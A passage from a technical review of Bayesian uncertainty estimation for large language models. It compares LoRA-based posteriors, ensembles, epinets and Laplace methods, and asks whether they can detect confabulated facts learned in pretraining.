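The choice to put noise only in $A$ follows from LoRA's initialization. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect on the pretrained model, even with noise in $A$. Noise in $B$ would be multiplied by the randomly initialized $A$ and disturb the model from the first step, and averaging out the resulting noise in the gradients would take an impractical number of samples. Keeping $B$ free of noise also halves the memory needed for the variances. The entries of the full weight matrix are still correlated, because they share the same random $A$.

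On Llama-2-7B, BLoB reduced calibration error from 29.8% to 9.4% on Winogrande-small and from 13.1% to 3.6% on ARC-Easy, with almost no change in accuracy. Laplace-LoRA had a lower calibration error on Winogrande-small, at 4.2%, but a much higher one on ARC-Easy, at 33.3%. These results average the predictions of ten sampled weight settings. When BLoB used only the means of its learned Gaussians, its calibration error on Winogrande-small was 20.6%. Nearly half of the improvement on that dataset therefore came from training with noise, which made a single model less overconfident, and not from comparing weight settings.

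### Posteriors over a few numbers

BLoB has to learn a standard deviation for every entry of $A$, which comes to 32,768 for an 8-by-4,096 matrix. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, reduce this to one per rank. Their method, ScalaBL, places a diagonal matrix between the two adapter matrices:

$$W'=W+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$$

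In ScalaBL, only the vector $s$ is random. At rank 8 it has eight entries, each with a mean and a standard deviation. On Qwen2.5-7B, this adds 912 parameters across all the adapters, compared with about 1.6 million for BLoB. ScalaBL cut calibration error on Winogrande-small from 20.1% to 8.9%, slightly worse than BLoB's 7.9%. On Winogrande-medium it did better than BLoB, with 3.6% against 5.1%. Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues (2025) also conclude, in *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence*, that a very low-dimensional space is enough if the projection into the full weights is suitable.

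DALorRA, short for data-adaptive lower-rank adaptation, replaces the Gaussian vector with random switches. The product $BA$ is a sum of simple matrices, one for each rank, and Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, give each term its own switch $z_j$:

$$W'=W+\sum_{j=1}^{r}z_j\,b_ja_j,\qquad z_j\in\{0,1\}$$

Here $b_j$ is a column of $B$ and $a_j$ a row of $A$. Training learns the probability that each switch is on, with a penalty for departing from a prior probability. Gradients can't pass through a variable that is either 0 or 1, so training uses a continuous approximation that takes values in between. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method adds only 520 parameters and reduces calibration error on ARC-Easy from 7.0% to 2.9%. Switching off a fixed number of ranks at random worked less well, and the best number to switch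 off varied between datasets.

*Bayesian-LoRA* makes both adapter matrices random and generates each from a much smaller random matrix $U$, which is 9-by-9 in the main experiments. Learned projections expand $U$ into the mean of the larger matrix, and the method adds Gaussian noise around that mean. A normalizing flow, an invertible function with learned parameters, allows $U$ to have a non-Gaussian distribution. The flow made little difference to calibration. Removing it raised calibration error on OpenBookQA only from 5.7% to 5.8%, though accuracy fell from 81.6% to 79.0%.

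With Llama-2-7B, Bayesian-LoRA reports a calibration error of 4.9% on Winogrande-small, against 30.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also tests worked solutions to mathematics problems, where the calibration error of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 12.2% to 5.8%. The comparison with BLoB is less reliable than it appears. The BLoB figures for the six question sets match those of Wang and colleagues to the last digit, which suggests that they were copied from the earlier paper. Bayesian-LoRA also trains with label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability to the wrong answers and can reduce overconfidence by itself.

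### IVON-LoRA: variances from the optimizer

Training software already keeps a number for each weight that says how large its steps should be. The standard optimizer, AdamW, bases it on recent squared gradients. IVON, the improved variational online Newton method, uses a running estimate of curvature instead, and this estimate also gives a posterior variance:

$$v_i=\frac{1}{\lambda(h_i+\delta)}$$

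where $h_i$ is the curvature for weight $i$, $\delta$ is a weight-decay term and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples. IVON gets the curvature from the noise it adds anyway. It multiplies the gradient at the sampled weight by that weight's distance from the mean, and divides by the variance. For a quadratic loss the gradient is $h_i(\theta_i-m_i)$, so the result averages to $h_i$ over many samples.

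In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) replaced AdamW with IVON when training adapters for Llama-2-7B. IVON's sampling and update took 2.8 milliseconds per step, and the rest of the step took 316 milliseconds. The table shows averages over six question sets, in percent.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 76.1 | 21.8 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 78.9 | 17.2 |
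| IVON, ten samples | 77.8 | 10.6 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 75.7 | 7.3 |

IVON gave the best accuracy, but Laplace-LoRA was better calibrated. A follow-up, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025), reports that IVON-LoRA outperforms both Laplace-LoRA and BLoB.

The width of this posterior depends partly on tuning. Doubling $\lambda$ halves every variance, and Cong and colleagues recommend the smallest value at which training remains stable. They also show that shrinking the variances after training recovers some accuracy but worsens calibration. Neither choice depends on how much the model has learned about a subject.

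### Training-Free Bayesianization: the largest tolerable noise

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, start with a finished adapter and add as much noise as it can tolerate. The procedure has three steps:

1. Use a singular value decomposition of $B$ to rewrite the adapter as an equivalent pair of matrices, $B'$ and $A'$. Each row of $A'$ then corresponds to one singular value $d_i$.
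2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/d_i$ to row $i$ of $A'$.
3. Search for the largest $\sigma$ that changes the average loss on some training examples by no more than a set tolerance, 0.3% in the main experiments.

The division in step 2 makes the noise equally strong in every direction that the adapter can reach. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.01, the two rows get noise of 0.005 and 0.02. Multiplying by $B'$ turns both into 0.01. All layers share the same $\sigma$, so the search is over a single number. It uses 500 examples and at most five rounds.

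The procedure reduced calibration error on ARC-Easy from 7.0% to 5.1% when it started from an ordinary adapter on Llama-3.1-8B. When it started from the mean weights of a BLoB adapter, it reduced the error on Winogrande-medium from 9.4% to 3.8%, slightly lower than the error with BLoB's learned variances.

Shi and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to a form of variational inference if the loss is locally convex and the prior is centred on the trained weights. For any strength of the prior penalty, some tolerance gives the same $\sigma$ as variational inference. The theorem does not show that 0.3% is the right tolerance. If the training set became ten times larger with examples of the same kind, the average loss and its sensitivity to noise would stay roughly the same. With a fixed tolerance, the search would therefore return roughly the same $\sigma$, whereas a true posterior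 would narrow by a factor of about three.

### C-LoRA: noise that depends on the question

The methods described so far use the same distribution of weights for every question. *C-LoRA*, or contextual low-rank adaptation (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025), lets the distribution change with the input. It places a small square matrix $E_x$ between $B$ and $A$. In each layer, a small network takes the product of $A$ and the layer's input and produces a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of $E_x$. At rank 8, $E_x$ has 64 entries, so the network has 128 outputs.

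Rahmati and colleagues say that C-LoRA deals only with aleatoric uncertainty, and suggest making $A$, $B$ or the small network random as well if epistemic uncertainty is needed. In ordinary variational inference, all the data share one set of random weights and a single prior penalty, so the posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. C-LoRA draws a fresh $E_x$ for each example and applies a penalty each time. More training data improve the small network but do not make the noise shrink towards zero. Disagreement between C-LoRA's samples is therefore not the mutual information that would indicate missing knowledge, although C-LoRA appears in the same comparisons as the other methods.

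### Calibration compared

Zhang and colleagues put most of these methods side by side on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives calibration error in percent. "TFB" is Training-Free Bayesianization.

| Method | Winogrande-small | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 17.0 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Dropout | 16.1 | 13.7 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Ensemble | 14.7 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 4.2 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
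| BLoB | 8.8 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| TFB | 8.2 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| C-LoRA | 16.8 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| DALorRA | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The calibration errors of BLoB, TFB and DALorRA differ by at most two points, and on Winogrande-small and ARC-Challenge the gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. Yet the methods approximate the posterior very differently: BLoB learns more than two million standard deviations, TFB tunes a single noise level, and DALorRA uses on/off switches. Either the exact shape of the posterior matters little, or multiple-choice calibration is too insensitive a test to show that it matters. The second explanation is plausible because temperature scaling, which has no posterior, had about half the calibration error of BLoB or Bayesian-LoRA on ARC-Challenge with Llama-2-7B.

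Unfamiliar subjects remain difficult for these models. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions, the ordinary model had a calibration error of 32.5% on college chemistry. BLoB, DALorRA and Laplace-LoRA all reduced the error to between 14% and 15%, but they answered no more than half of the questions correctly.

### Ensembles of networks and adapters

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) train the same network several times, each from a different random starting point and with the data in a different order, then average the predicted probabilities. The networks tend to agree on inputs like the training data and to differ elsewhere, where the data allow more than one solution.

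A LoRA ensemble avoids repeating the pretraining by training several adapters on one frozen model, as Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) proposed in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*. All members begin as the same model because $B$ starts at zero, but they diverge during training because each has a different random $A$. An adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 4.5 million weights, so ten of them add less than 1% to the model's storage. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, treat the adapters as samples from an approximate posterior and use the members' disagreement to study what Mistral-7B learns and retains during fine-tuning.

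In the adapter papers, ensembles are usually a weak baseline, perhaps partly because of how those papers combine the members. Wang and colleagues, who developed BLoB, average the logits of three adapters instead of their probabilities. If two members give an answer a probability of 0.99 and the third gives it 0.30, the average probability is 0.76. Averaging the logits gives 0.94, which hides most of the disagreement. Their paper also appears to mix up the results of two methods. On OpenBookQA, one table gives the ensemble a calibration error of 15.3% and a single adapter with weight decay 13.3%, while another table reverses the two numbers.

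Ensembles did much better on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Samplawski and colleagues found that an ensemble of three adapters had the lowest calibration error on four of the six question sets, ahead of both BLoB and ScalaBL. Ordinary fine-tuning was much better calibrated than on the 7-billion-weight model, so there was less overconfidence for a Bayesian method to correct. Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor.

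### Cheaper imitations of an ensemble

BatchEnsemble lets the members share nearly all their weights. Wen, Tran and Ba introduced it in *BatchEnsemble* (2020). Member $k$ multiplies a shared matrix, entry by entry, with the product of two vectors of its own:

$$W_k=W\circ(r_ks_k^\top)$$

This is equivalent to rescaling the layer's inputs by $s_k$ and its outputs by $r_k$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, each member needs 8,192 numbers, an eighth as many as a rank-8 adapter. A processor can run all members in one batch because they use the same $W$. The members are less varied, however, because each can strengthen or weaken existing signals but cannot form new combinations of them within a layer.

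Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards and averages several runs, which requires no extra weights. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that this can be interpreted as variational inference. Ian Osband objected the same year that, with a fixed dropout rate, the noise does not shrink as data accumulate. If a weight $m$ is kept with probability 0.9, and the software divides it by 0.9 to keep its average unchanged, its standard deviation is $m/3$ regardless of the number of training examples.

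Dropout also doesn't suit most current language models. Doyle (2025), in *BayesLoRA*, points out that most omit it from their core layers because very large training sets make it unnecessary. Switching it on in such a model would remove signals that the network has always had, so the answers would partly reflect damage to the network. Adapters are often trained with dropout, so Doyle applies it only there.

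His test used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Two familiar reviews produced a variance of zero to five decimal places, and a sentence about company earnings produced 0.00124. A nonsense sentence produced only 0.00032, less than the 0.00038 for an ambiguous film review. Doyle shows that such inputs can escape detection because the noise multiplies the adapter's response, so the variance is zero for any input to which the adapter does not respond. The same argument applies to the switches in DALorRA and the scaling factors in ScalaBL, which also act on the output of $A$. BLoB avoids this problem because noise added to $A$ itself can produce variance for any input.

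An epinet is a small network that imitates an ensemble on top of one large model. Osband, Wen and colleagues introduced it in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). It takes the large model's internal features $\phi(x)$ and a random vector $z$, and adds a correction to the output:

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma_{\text{learned}}(\phi(x),z)+\sigma_{\text{fixed}}(\phi(x),z)$$

Each value of $z$ acts as one ensemble member. The fixed network's random weights make the members differ from the start. Training adjusts the learned network until the sum fits the data for every $z$. This forces the learned network to cancel the fixed network's variation only where there are data, so the members' predictions still differ elsewhere. The large model runs only once per input, however many values of $z$ the user tries. In the original experiments, epinets outperformed ensembles of hundreds of networks with a small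 fraction of the computation.

### Whether an ensemble is a posterior

Averaging the ensemble members' predictions has the same form as the Bayesian average over $K$ sampled weight settings. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that ensembling therefore approximates Bayesian inference well, often better than methods with a more explicit Bayesian derivation. They reason that separate training runs reach different solutions, while a single Gaussian describes only the region around one solution.

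However, the ensemble's members are end points of training, not random draws from the posterior. In the one-weight model from the previous section, after 9 successes in 10 trials, every training run ends at the same logit, 2.20, wherever it starts. An ensemble of a thousand such models therefore has no spread, although the Laplace approximation gives a standard deviation of 1.05. In a large network, the ensemble's spread depends on how many separate solutions training can reach, and the prior has little influence on it.

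Adding the right randomness repairs this in simple cases. Suppose the data are $n$ measurements $y_i$ of an unknown $w$, with noise of variance 1, and the prior for $w$ is a standard Gaussian. For each member, add fresh noise $\varepsilon_i$ to every measurement and draw a starting guess $w_0$ from the prior. Then find the $w$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i+\varepsilon_i-w)^2+(w-w_0)^2$$

The solution is $\big(\sum_i(y_i+\varepsilon_i)+w_0\big)/(n+1)$. Its variance across members is $1/(n+1)$, which equals the variance of the true posterior. The fixed random network in an epinet serves the same purpose as $w_0$.

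He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh extended this reasoning to infinitely wide networks in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020). They found that a standard ensemble of such networks does not sample from a posterior, but that it does after a suitable random function is added to each member. D'Angelo and Fortuin also dispute that standard ensembles are Bayesian in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles Are Bayesian* (2021). They argue that the members need an added force to push them apart, because otherwise nothing prevents them from collapsing onto the same solution.

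The practical case for ensembles is stronger than the theoretical one. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posteriors of small image and text classifiers with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which requires a great deal of computation but is much more faithful to the posterior. Ordinary ensembles made predictions closer to those of the samples than standard variational inference did. Nobody has comparable samples for a large language model, so this result may not carry over.

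### Costs

The table gives training time and peak memory as multiples of those for one ordinary adapter. A pass is one run of the large model. A multiple-choice question needs one pass per weight setting, but a written answer needs one per weight setting for every token. The papers used different models and processors, so small differences mean little. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

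Some of the reported figures need qualification. Three adapters need three times the memory only if they are trained at the same time rather than one after another. TFB's search requires a trained adapter, so the adapter's training time counts too. On BoolQ, Shi and colleagues measured 6,489 seconds for training the adapter and 1,452 for the search, slightly more in total than BLoB's 7,251. DALorRA trained in much less time than ordinary LoRA, but the difference is hard to attribute to the method. Its switches affect less than 0.1% of the model's weights, so the saving more likely comes from the code or settings.

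| Method | Extra parameters | Training time | Peak memory | Passes per answer | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | about 5 million, stored after training | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1, plus gradients | *Bayesian-LoRA* |
| BLoB | 2.1 million | 1.06 | 1.07–1.14 | 10 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ScalaBL | 912 | – | – | 10 | Samplawski and colleagues |
| DALorRA | 520 | 0.60–0.72 | 1.19–1.21 | 10 | Zhang and colleagues |
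| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.42 million | 1.23 | 1.00 | 4 | *Bayesian-LoRA* |
| IVON-LoRA | one variance per adapter weight | 1.01 | – | 10 | Cong and colleagues |
| TFB | one noise level | 1.22–4.56, with the adapter | 0.55–0.80 for the search | 10 | Shi and colleagues |
| C-LoRA | 0.58 million | 2.73–3.75 | 1.39–1.46 | 10 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Three-adapter ensemble | 9 million | 3 | 3, or 1 in turn | 3 | *Bayesian-LoRA* |
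| BatchEnsemble | two vectors per member and matrix | – | – | 1 per member, in one batch | – |
| Epinet | one small network | – | – | 1, plus small ones | – |

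## Can a posterior over weights cover what a large model learned in pretraining?

Most adapter methods add little computation to training, so they can run on large models. But nearly everything a model can recall about people, places and court cases comes from pretraining, and a fine-tuning set usually has only a few thousand examples. An adapter method could therefore run on a model of any size and still measure only the uncertainty that the fine-tuning examples leave unresolved.

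### The largest models tested

Qwen2.5-32B appears to be the largest language model with a tested weight posterior. Samplawski and colleagues applied ScalaBL to it in 2025 and called the result the largest Bayesian language model to date, with about four times as many base weights as in earlier work. *Bayesian-LoRA* later tested the slightly smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token.

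Developers of the leading closed models generally keep the models' sizes secret, so an exact comparison is impossible. DeepSeek-V3, the open model from 2024 that made up three birthdays for Kalai, has 671 billion weights, about 21 times as many as Qwen2.5-32B.

The figure of 32 billion is also a poor measure of how much of the model the posterior covers, because ScalaBL makes only eight numbers random in each adapted layer and leaves every pretrained weight fixed. The count of eight depends on the adapter's rank and not on the base model's width, so the method could probably run on much larger models, given enough compute to run them ten times per answer.

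### What an adapter posterior leaves out

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues write the prediction of a Bayesian adapter as

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\int P(y\mid x,W_0,\Delta)\,p(\Delta\mid D)\,d\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the adapter matrices, $W_0$ for the pretrained weights and $D$ for the fine-tuning data. $W_0$ has the same value throughout the integral, and $D$ contains none of the pretraining text. If pretraining left a false belief in $W_0$, every sampled model starts out with it, and it can survive in all of them.

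Samplawski and colleagues say that the adapter posterior still captures uncertainty in the full weight space. This is true in the sense that each sampled adapter changes the full weight matrices. But the samples all lie close to one pretrained model, and the law of total variance shows what that omits. Let $f$ be the difference in logits between two possible answers, and let the pretrained weights $W$ vary as well:

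$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\mathbb{E}_W\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid W)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid W]\big)$$

The first term of the variance is the disagreement among adapters on the same base model, and the second is the disagreement among base models that other, equally good pretraining runs would have produced. Adapter methods use a single base model, so they estimate only the first term. For a fact that the model could only have learned in pretraining, the second term may be nearly all of the variance.

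Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 5,000 trivia questions and then asks for the birthday of a minor 19th-century botanist. By an accident of pretraining, the base model favours 3 July over 15 June by 4 logits, which gives 3 July a probability of 0.98 if these are the only candidates. The trivia questions never mention the botanist, and the sampled adapters shift the difference by a standard deviation of only 0.5. Nearly all the samples then give 3 July a probability between 0.95 and 0.99, and the mutual information is about 0.002 nats. A second pretraining run might have favoured 15 June by 4 logits. Comparing the two base models would then give 0.60 nats, which would show that the date was arbitrary.

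### Whether adapters disagree about unfamiliar facts

The example assumes that the adapters barely affect the answer about the botanist. Defenders of adapter posteriors can reply that adapters trained on the same data should extrapolate differently where the evidence is thin. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, work out the extreme case for the linearized Laplace approximation. If the gradients for a new question are orthogonal to those for all the training examples, the data do nothing to narrow the posterior in that direction. The covariance of the logits is then

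$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,J(x)J(x)^\top$$

which is the full width of the prior. With a wide enough prior, the adapters would disagree about the botanist after all.

However, this spread depends on how much a question resembles the fine-tuning data, which is different from how well the base model learned the answer. If the trivia set contains no geography, the adapters' predictions might differ on the capital of France, even though the base model learned it from many examples. Their predictions might also be similar on the botanist question, because the set contains many other questions about birthdays, and their gradients could be similar to that question's gradient.

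The prior width $1/\lambda$ is also a problem. Researchers usually set it after fine-tuning. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate it beforehand, but they use only the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data. The amount of disagreement about the botanist would therefore depend on a constant fitted to questions about other subjects.

One experiment gives the reply some support. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue for sampling from the posterior directly instead of fitting a Gaussian to it, and they collect recent results that favour this approach. In one, Duffield and colleagues sampled 218 million of Llama 3's 8 billion weights during fine-tuning. Sampling raised the AUROC for recognizing text unlike the training data from 0.80 to 0.95, while the loss on English text rose slightly, from 4.20 to 4.40. Disagreement between samples can therefore reveal that a text is unfamiliar to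 a large model. But an unfamiliar kind of text is probably easier to recognize than an unknown fact, since a question about an obscure botanist looks much like one about a famous botanist.

Rosso and colleagues found contrary evidence when they applied Laplace-LoRA to Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, after fine-tuning it on question pairs from the website Quora and on ARC. On average, the uncertainty stayed flat however much of the fine-tuning data they used, even though the posterior is based on that data. They attribute this to the pretraining data, which is so much larger that the fine-tuning set hardly matters. The method could also be the cause, since training examples that the model already answers with near certainty add almost no curvature. They did not examine which individual questions received high uncertainty, so their result does not show whether adapters disagree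 about facts the base model lacks.

A direct test would need a model whose pretraining text is public, so that researchers could count how often each fact occurs in it. They would fine-tune several adapters on trivia that doesn't mention the people in the test, then ask each adapter for those people's birthdays in identical wording. If the reply is right, the adapters should disagree more about people who appear once in the pretraining text than about people who appear a thousand times. Their disagreement should also predict errors better than the base model's entropy does. Researchers would put the same questions to several separately pretrained models. The objection would gain strong support if those models confidently gave different dates while all the adapters on any one of them agreed.

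### Posteriors over the pretrained weights

The objection would be much weaker if the posterior covered the pretrained weights and the text that produced them. The IVON optimizer makes this possible for small models. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) used it to train three models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens. For the largest, which had 773 million weights, IVON reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text, from 13.0 with AdamW to 12.6. Averaging over enough models drawn from the posterior reduced it further. The experiment did not test whether the sampled models disagree about invented facts.

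Later work has not used larger models. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) improves IVON's results, but its pretraining experiment uses the version of GPT-2 with 125 million weights. The improvement took extra computation and gave about the same result as tripling the batch size, so it brought no real gain in speed.

Other researchers leave pretraining alone and sample around the finished weights. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) does this for a reward model, which scores answers for use in training, built on Gemma 2 9B. Its samples come from the distribution

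$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big\}$$

where $w^*$ is the trained setting, $L_n$ the average loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants that the researchers choose. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes ordinary gradient steps and adds Gaussian noise to each.

The second term in the exponent keeps the samples close to $w^*$. In a direction that does not affect the loss, this term alone sets the variance, at $1/\gamma$. How much the samples disagree about a fact with no evidence would therefore depend on the researchers' choice of $\gamma$, much as it depends on $\lambda$ for adapters. Another pretraining run might also have produced a base model that learned a different birthday, and that model's weights may lie far outside the sampled region.

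Sampling is difficult at this scale. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), standard chains moved the weights well outside the local region under study. The paper therefore treats the output as the model's response to a larger disturbance, not as a sample of the local posterior. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) limits most of its language-model sampling to the attention weights, which control how the network combines information from different tokens. These studies use the samples to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, examine its components or remove bias, but do not test whether the samples can help detect wrong answers.

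| Model | Total weights | Random part | Data behind the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ScalaBL) | 32 billion | eight numbers per adapted layer | fine-tuning set |
| Llama 3 8B (Duffield and colleagues) | 8 billion | 218 million weights | fine-tuning set |
| GPT-2 design (IVON) | 773 million | all weights | pretraining text |

The largest model in the table has about 41 times as many weights as the largest one whose posterior covers pretraining. Sommer and Rügamer recommend working on mid-sized problems for now, because only crude approximations are feasible for models with billions of weights.

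### Disagreement in wider networks

Even a posterior over all the weights might become less informative as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that measured disagreement tends to shrink in larger models, an effect he calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. His explanation starts from an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles.

Take a large collection of networks and divide it into groups of $M$. Each group makes one prediction, the average over its members:

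$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{E}_i)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,\theta_{i,j})$$

As $M$ grows, every group's average approaches the average over all possible networks. The groups then make the same prediction, so the mutual information between the answer and the choice of group falls to zero, even though the individual networks' predictions differ as much as before.

Suppose half of all networks are certain that the botanist's birthday is 3 July and the other half are certain that it is 15 June. With many randomly formed groups, the results in nats are:

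| Networks per group | Predictive entropy | Disagreement between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.005 |

Predictive entropy stays the same, so a detector based on total uncertainty would still flag the question, but one based on disagreement would miss it.

Kirsch tested the argument with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. He compared them singly, then in 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. The larger the groups, the less they disagreed about photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had seen in training. The AUROC for telling these photographs from familiar ones also fell slowly. (The paper calls the networks ResNet-50 in one place and Wide-ResNet-28-1, a smaller design, in another.)

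The comparison changes both the number of groups and their size. When disagreement is small, measuring it between two groups instead of 24 roughly halves its expected value, even if the groups are no more alike. Averaging within groups of 12 should reduce disagreement about twelvefold, so averaging is still likely to be the main cause of the drop.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network resembles one of these groups because its layers average over many units. He trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and varied the width of their layers. As the networks widened, their accuracy stayed about the same, but they disagreed less, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. Yet the AUROC for telling clothing from digits improved slightly.

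These two results are compatible, because dividing the disagreement on every input by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged. Collapse does more harm to a system that uses a fixed threshold or estimates disagreement from a few samples, where sampling noise can hide a small difference.

Kirsch also extracted ten subnetworks from one wide MNIST network by switching off some of its weights. They disagreed with each other about as much as ten separately trained wide networks did, which fits the hypothesis but does not prove it. Kirsch also reads the theory of infinitely wide networks as implying that all members of an ensemble end up with the same function, which goes too far. The members share the same training dynamics but start from different random functions, and the differences can persist away from the data. This is why He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh could study the spread of such ensembles.

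All this evidence comes from small networks and vision models. Rosso and colleagues found that disagreement fell with size in vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. In ResNets of 12 to 60 million weights, they found that it rose with size under IVON but not under dropout. It is unknown whether disagreement shrinks with size in language models with billions of weights.

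### Scaling laws for uncertainty

Rosso and colleagues also asked how quickly uncertainty falls as training data increase. For simple models in which the data determine every parameter, theory predicts that epistemic uncertainty is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. In a deep network, many settings of the weights give the same function, so the theory does not apply. They fitted a more general power law:

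$$U(N)\propto N^{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the fitted exponent. Ten times as much data reduces the uncertainty to 10% of its original value if $\gamma = -1$, but only to 63% if $\gamma = -0.2$.

Rosso and colleagues tested ResNets, wider ResNets and vision transformers on standard image sets, using mainly dropout, ensembles and sampling to get different weight settings. The only language model they trained from scratch was a two-layer version of GPT-2, which learned to add numbers modulo 97. Uncertainty generally followed a power law, but the exponents depended on the architecture, the dropout rate and the training schedule in ways they could not predict.

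| Setting | What grows | Exponent for epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Linearized Laplace, small network | training data | approaches −1 |
| ResNets with dropout and an optimizer that seeks flat minima | training data | positive |
| Vision transformers with dropout | model size | between −0.2 and 0 |

If the last result held for language models, making a model 100 times larger would leave at least 40% of its disagreement. That would be a much milder collapse than in the ensemble of ensembles, but nobody has checked this at that scale.

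Many of the fits use four subsets, containing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data. A fourfold range is too narrow to establish a power law with much confidence. Measured aleatoric uncertainty also often fell with more data, although it should not. This suggests that the measures do not fully separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice.

Rosso and colleagues conclude that even very large datasets typically leave too much epistemic uncertainty to ignore, so it is still worth measuring. But for confabulation, average uncertainty over a test set can mislead. Another trillion tokens of pretraining text could reduce the average while adding nothing about the botanist, so a favourable exponent does not show that any particular answer is well founded.

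### A few directions of high curvature

A method from October 2026 returns to the Laplace approximation and makes it cheap enough to use on all the weights of a finished network. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, keep only the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the trained weights $\theta_0$ and find the $d$ directions $p_j$ with the largest curvatures $\lambda_j$. The algorithm multiplies the curvature matrix by one vector at a time, using a forward and a backward pass through the network, and never builds the matrix.
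2. Give each direction the variance $\sigma_j^2=1/(\beta\lambda_j+1/\sigma_0^2)$, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance and $\beta$ sets the weight of the data.
3. Draw random steps along these directions, add them to $\theta_0$, and run the network with the resulting weights.
4. For numerical predictions, increase $d$ until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a held-out set of answers.

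With three directions, the algorithm works with 13 vectors, each with one number per weight. For a 7-billion-weight model at two bytes per number, these vectors would take up 182 gigabytes, compared with about 98 exabytes for the full Hessian.

The important choice is $\beta$. In ordinary Bayesian inference for classification, $\beta = N$, so the variances shrink as data accumulate. Edeling and Coveney prefer $\beta = 1$, which means using the average loss instead of the sum. With a curvature of 1, a prior variance of 1 and a million examples, $\beta = N$ gives a standard deviation of 0.001 and $\beta = 1$ gives 0.71.

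Their choice of directions worked well for predicting the strength of concrete with a network of about a million weights. Three directions reached 90% coverage, while the ordinary choice reached only about 60% with 50. It worked less well for a small recurrent language model that writes molecules as strings of characters, with 1.6 million weights and a vocabulary of 34 tokens. Without added noise, 8,692 of every 10,000 strings were valid molecules. The ordinary posterior barely changed that number, but the new one reduced it to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three.

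Confabulation would be hard to detect this way. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the variances do not shrink merely because there are more data, so their size does not indicate how much evidence the network has seen. The method also varies the weights only along the directions that the data constrain most and holds them fixed along the flat ones. If the training text never mentions the botanist, the weights that affect only the botanist's birthday lie in flat directions, so the samples would all give the same date.

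Edeling and Coveney leave fine-tuned language models to future work. Highfield (2026), who has co-authored other work with Coveney, writes in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

### Uncertainty outside the weights

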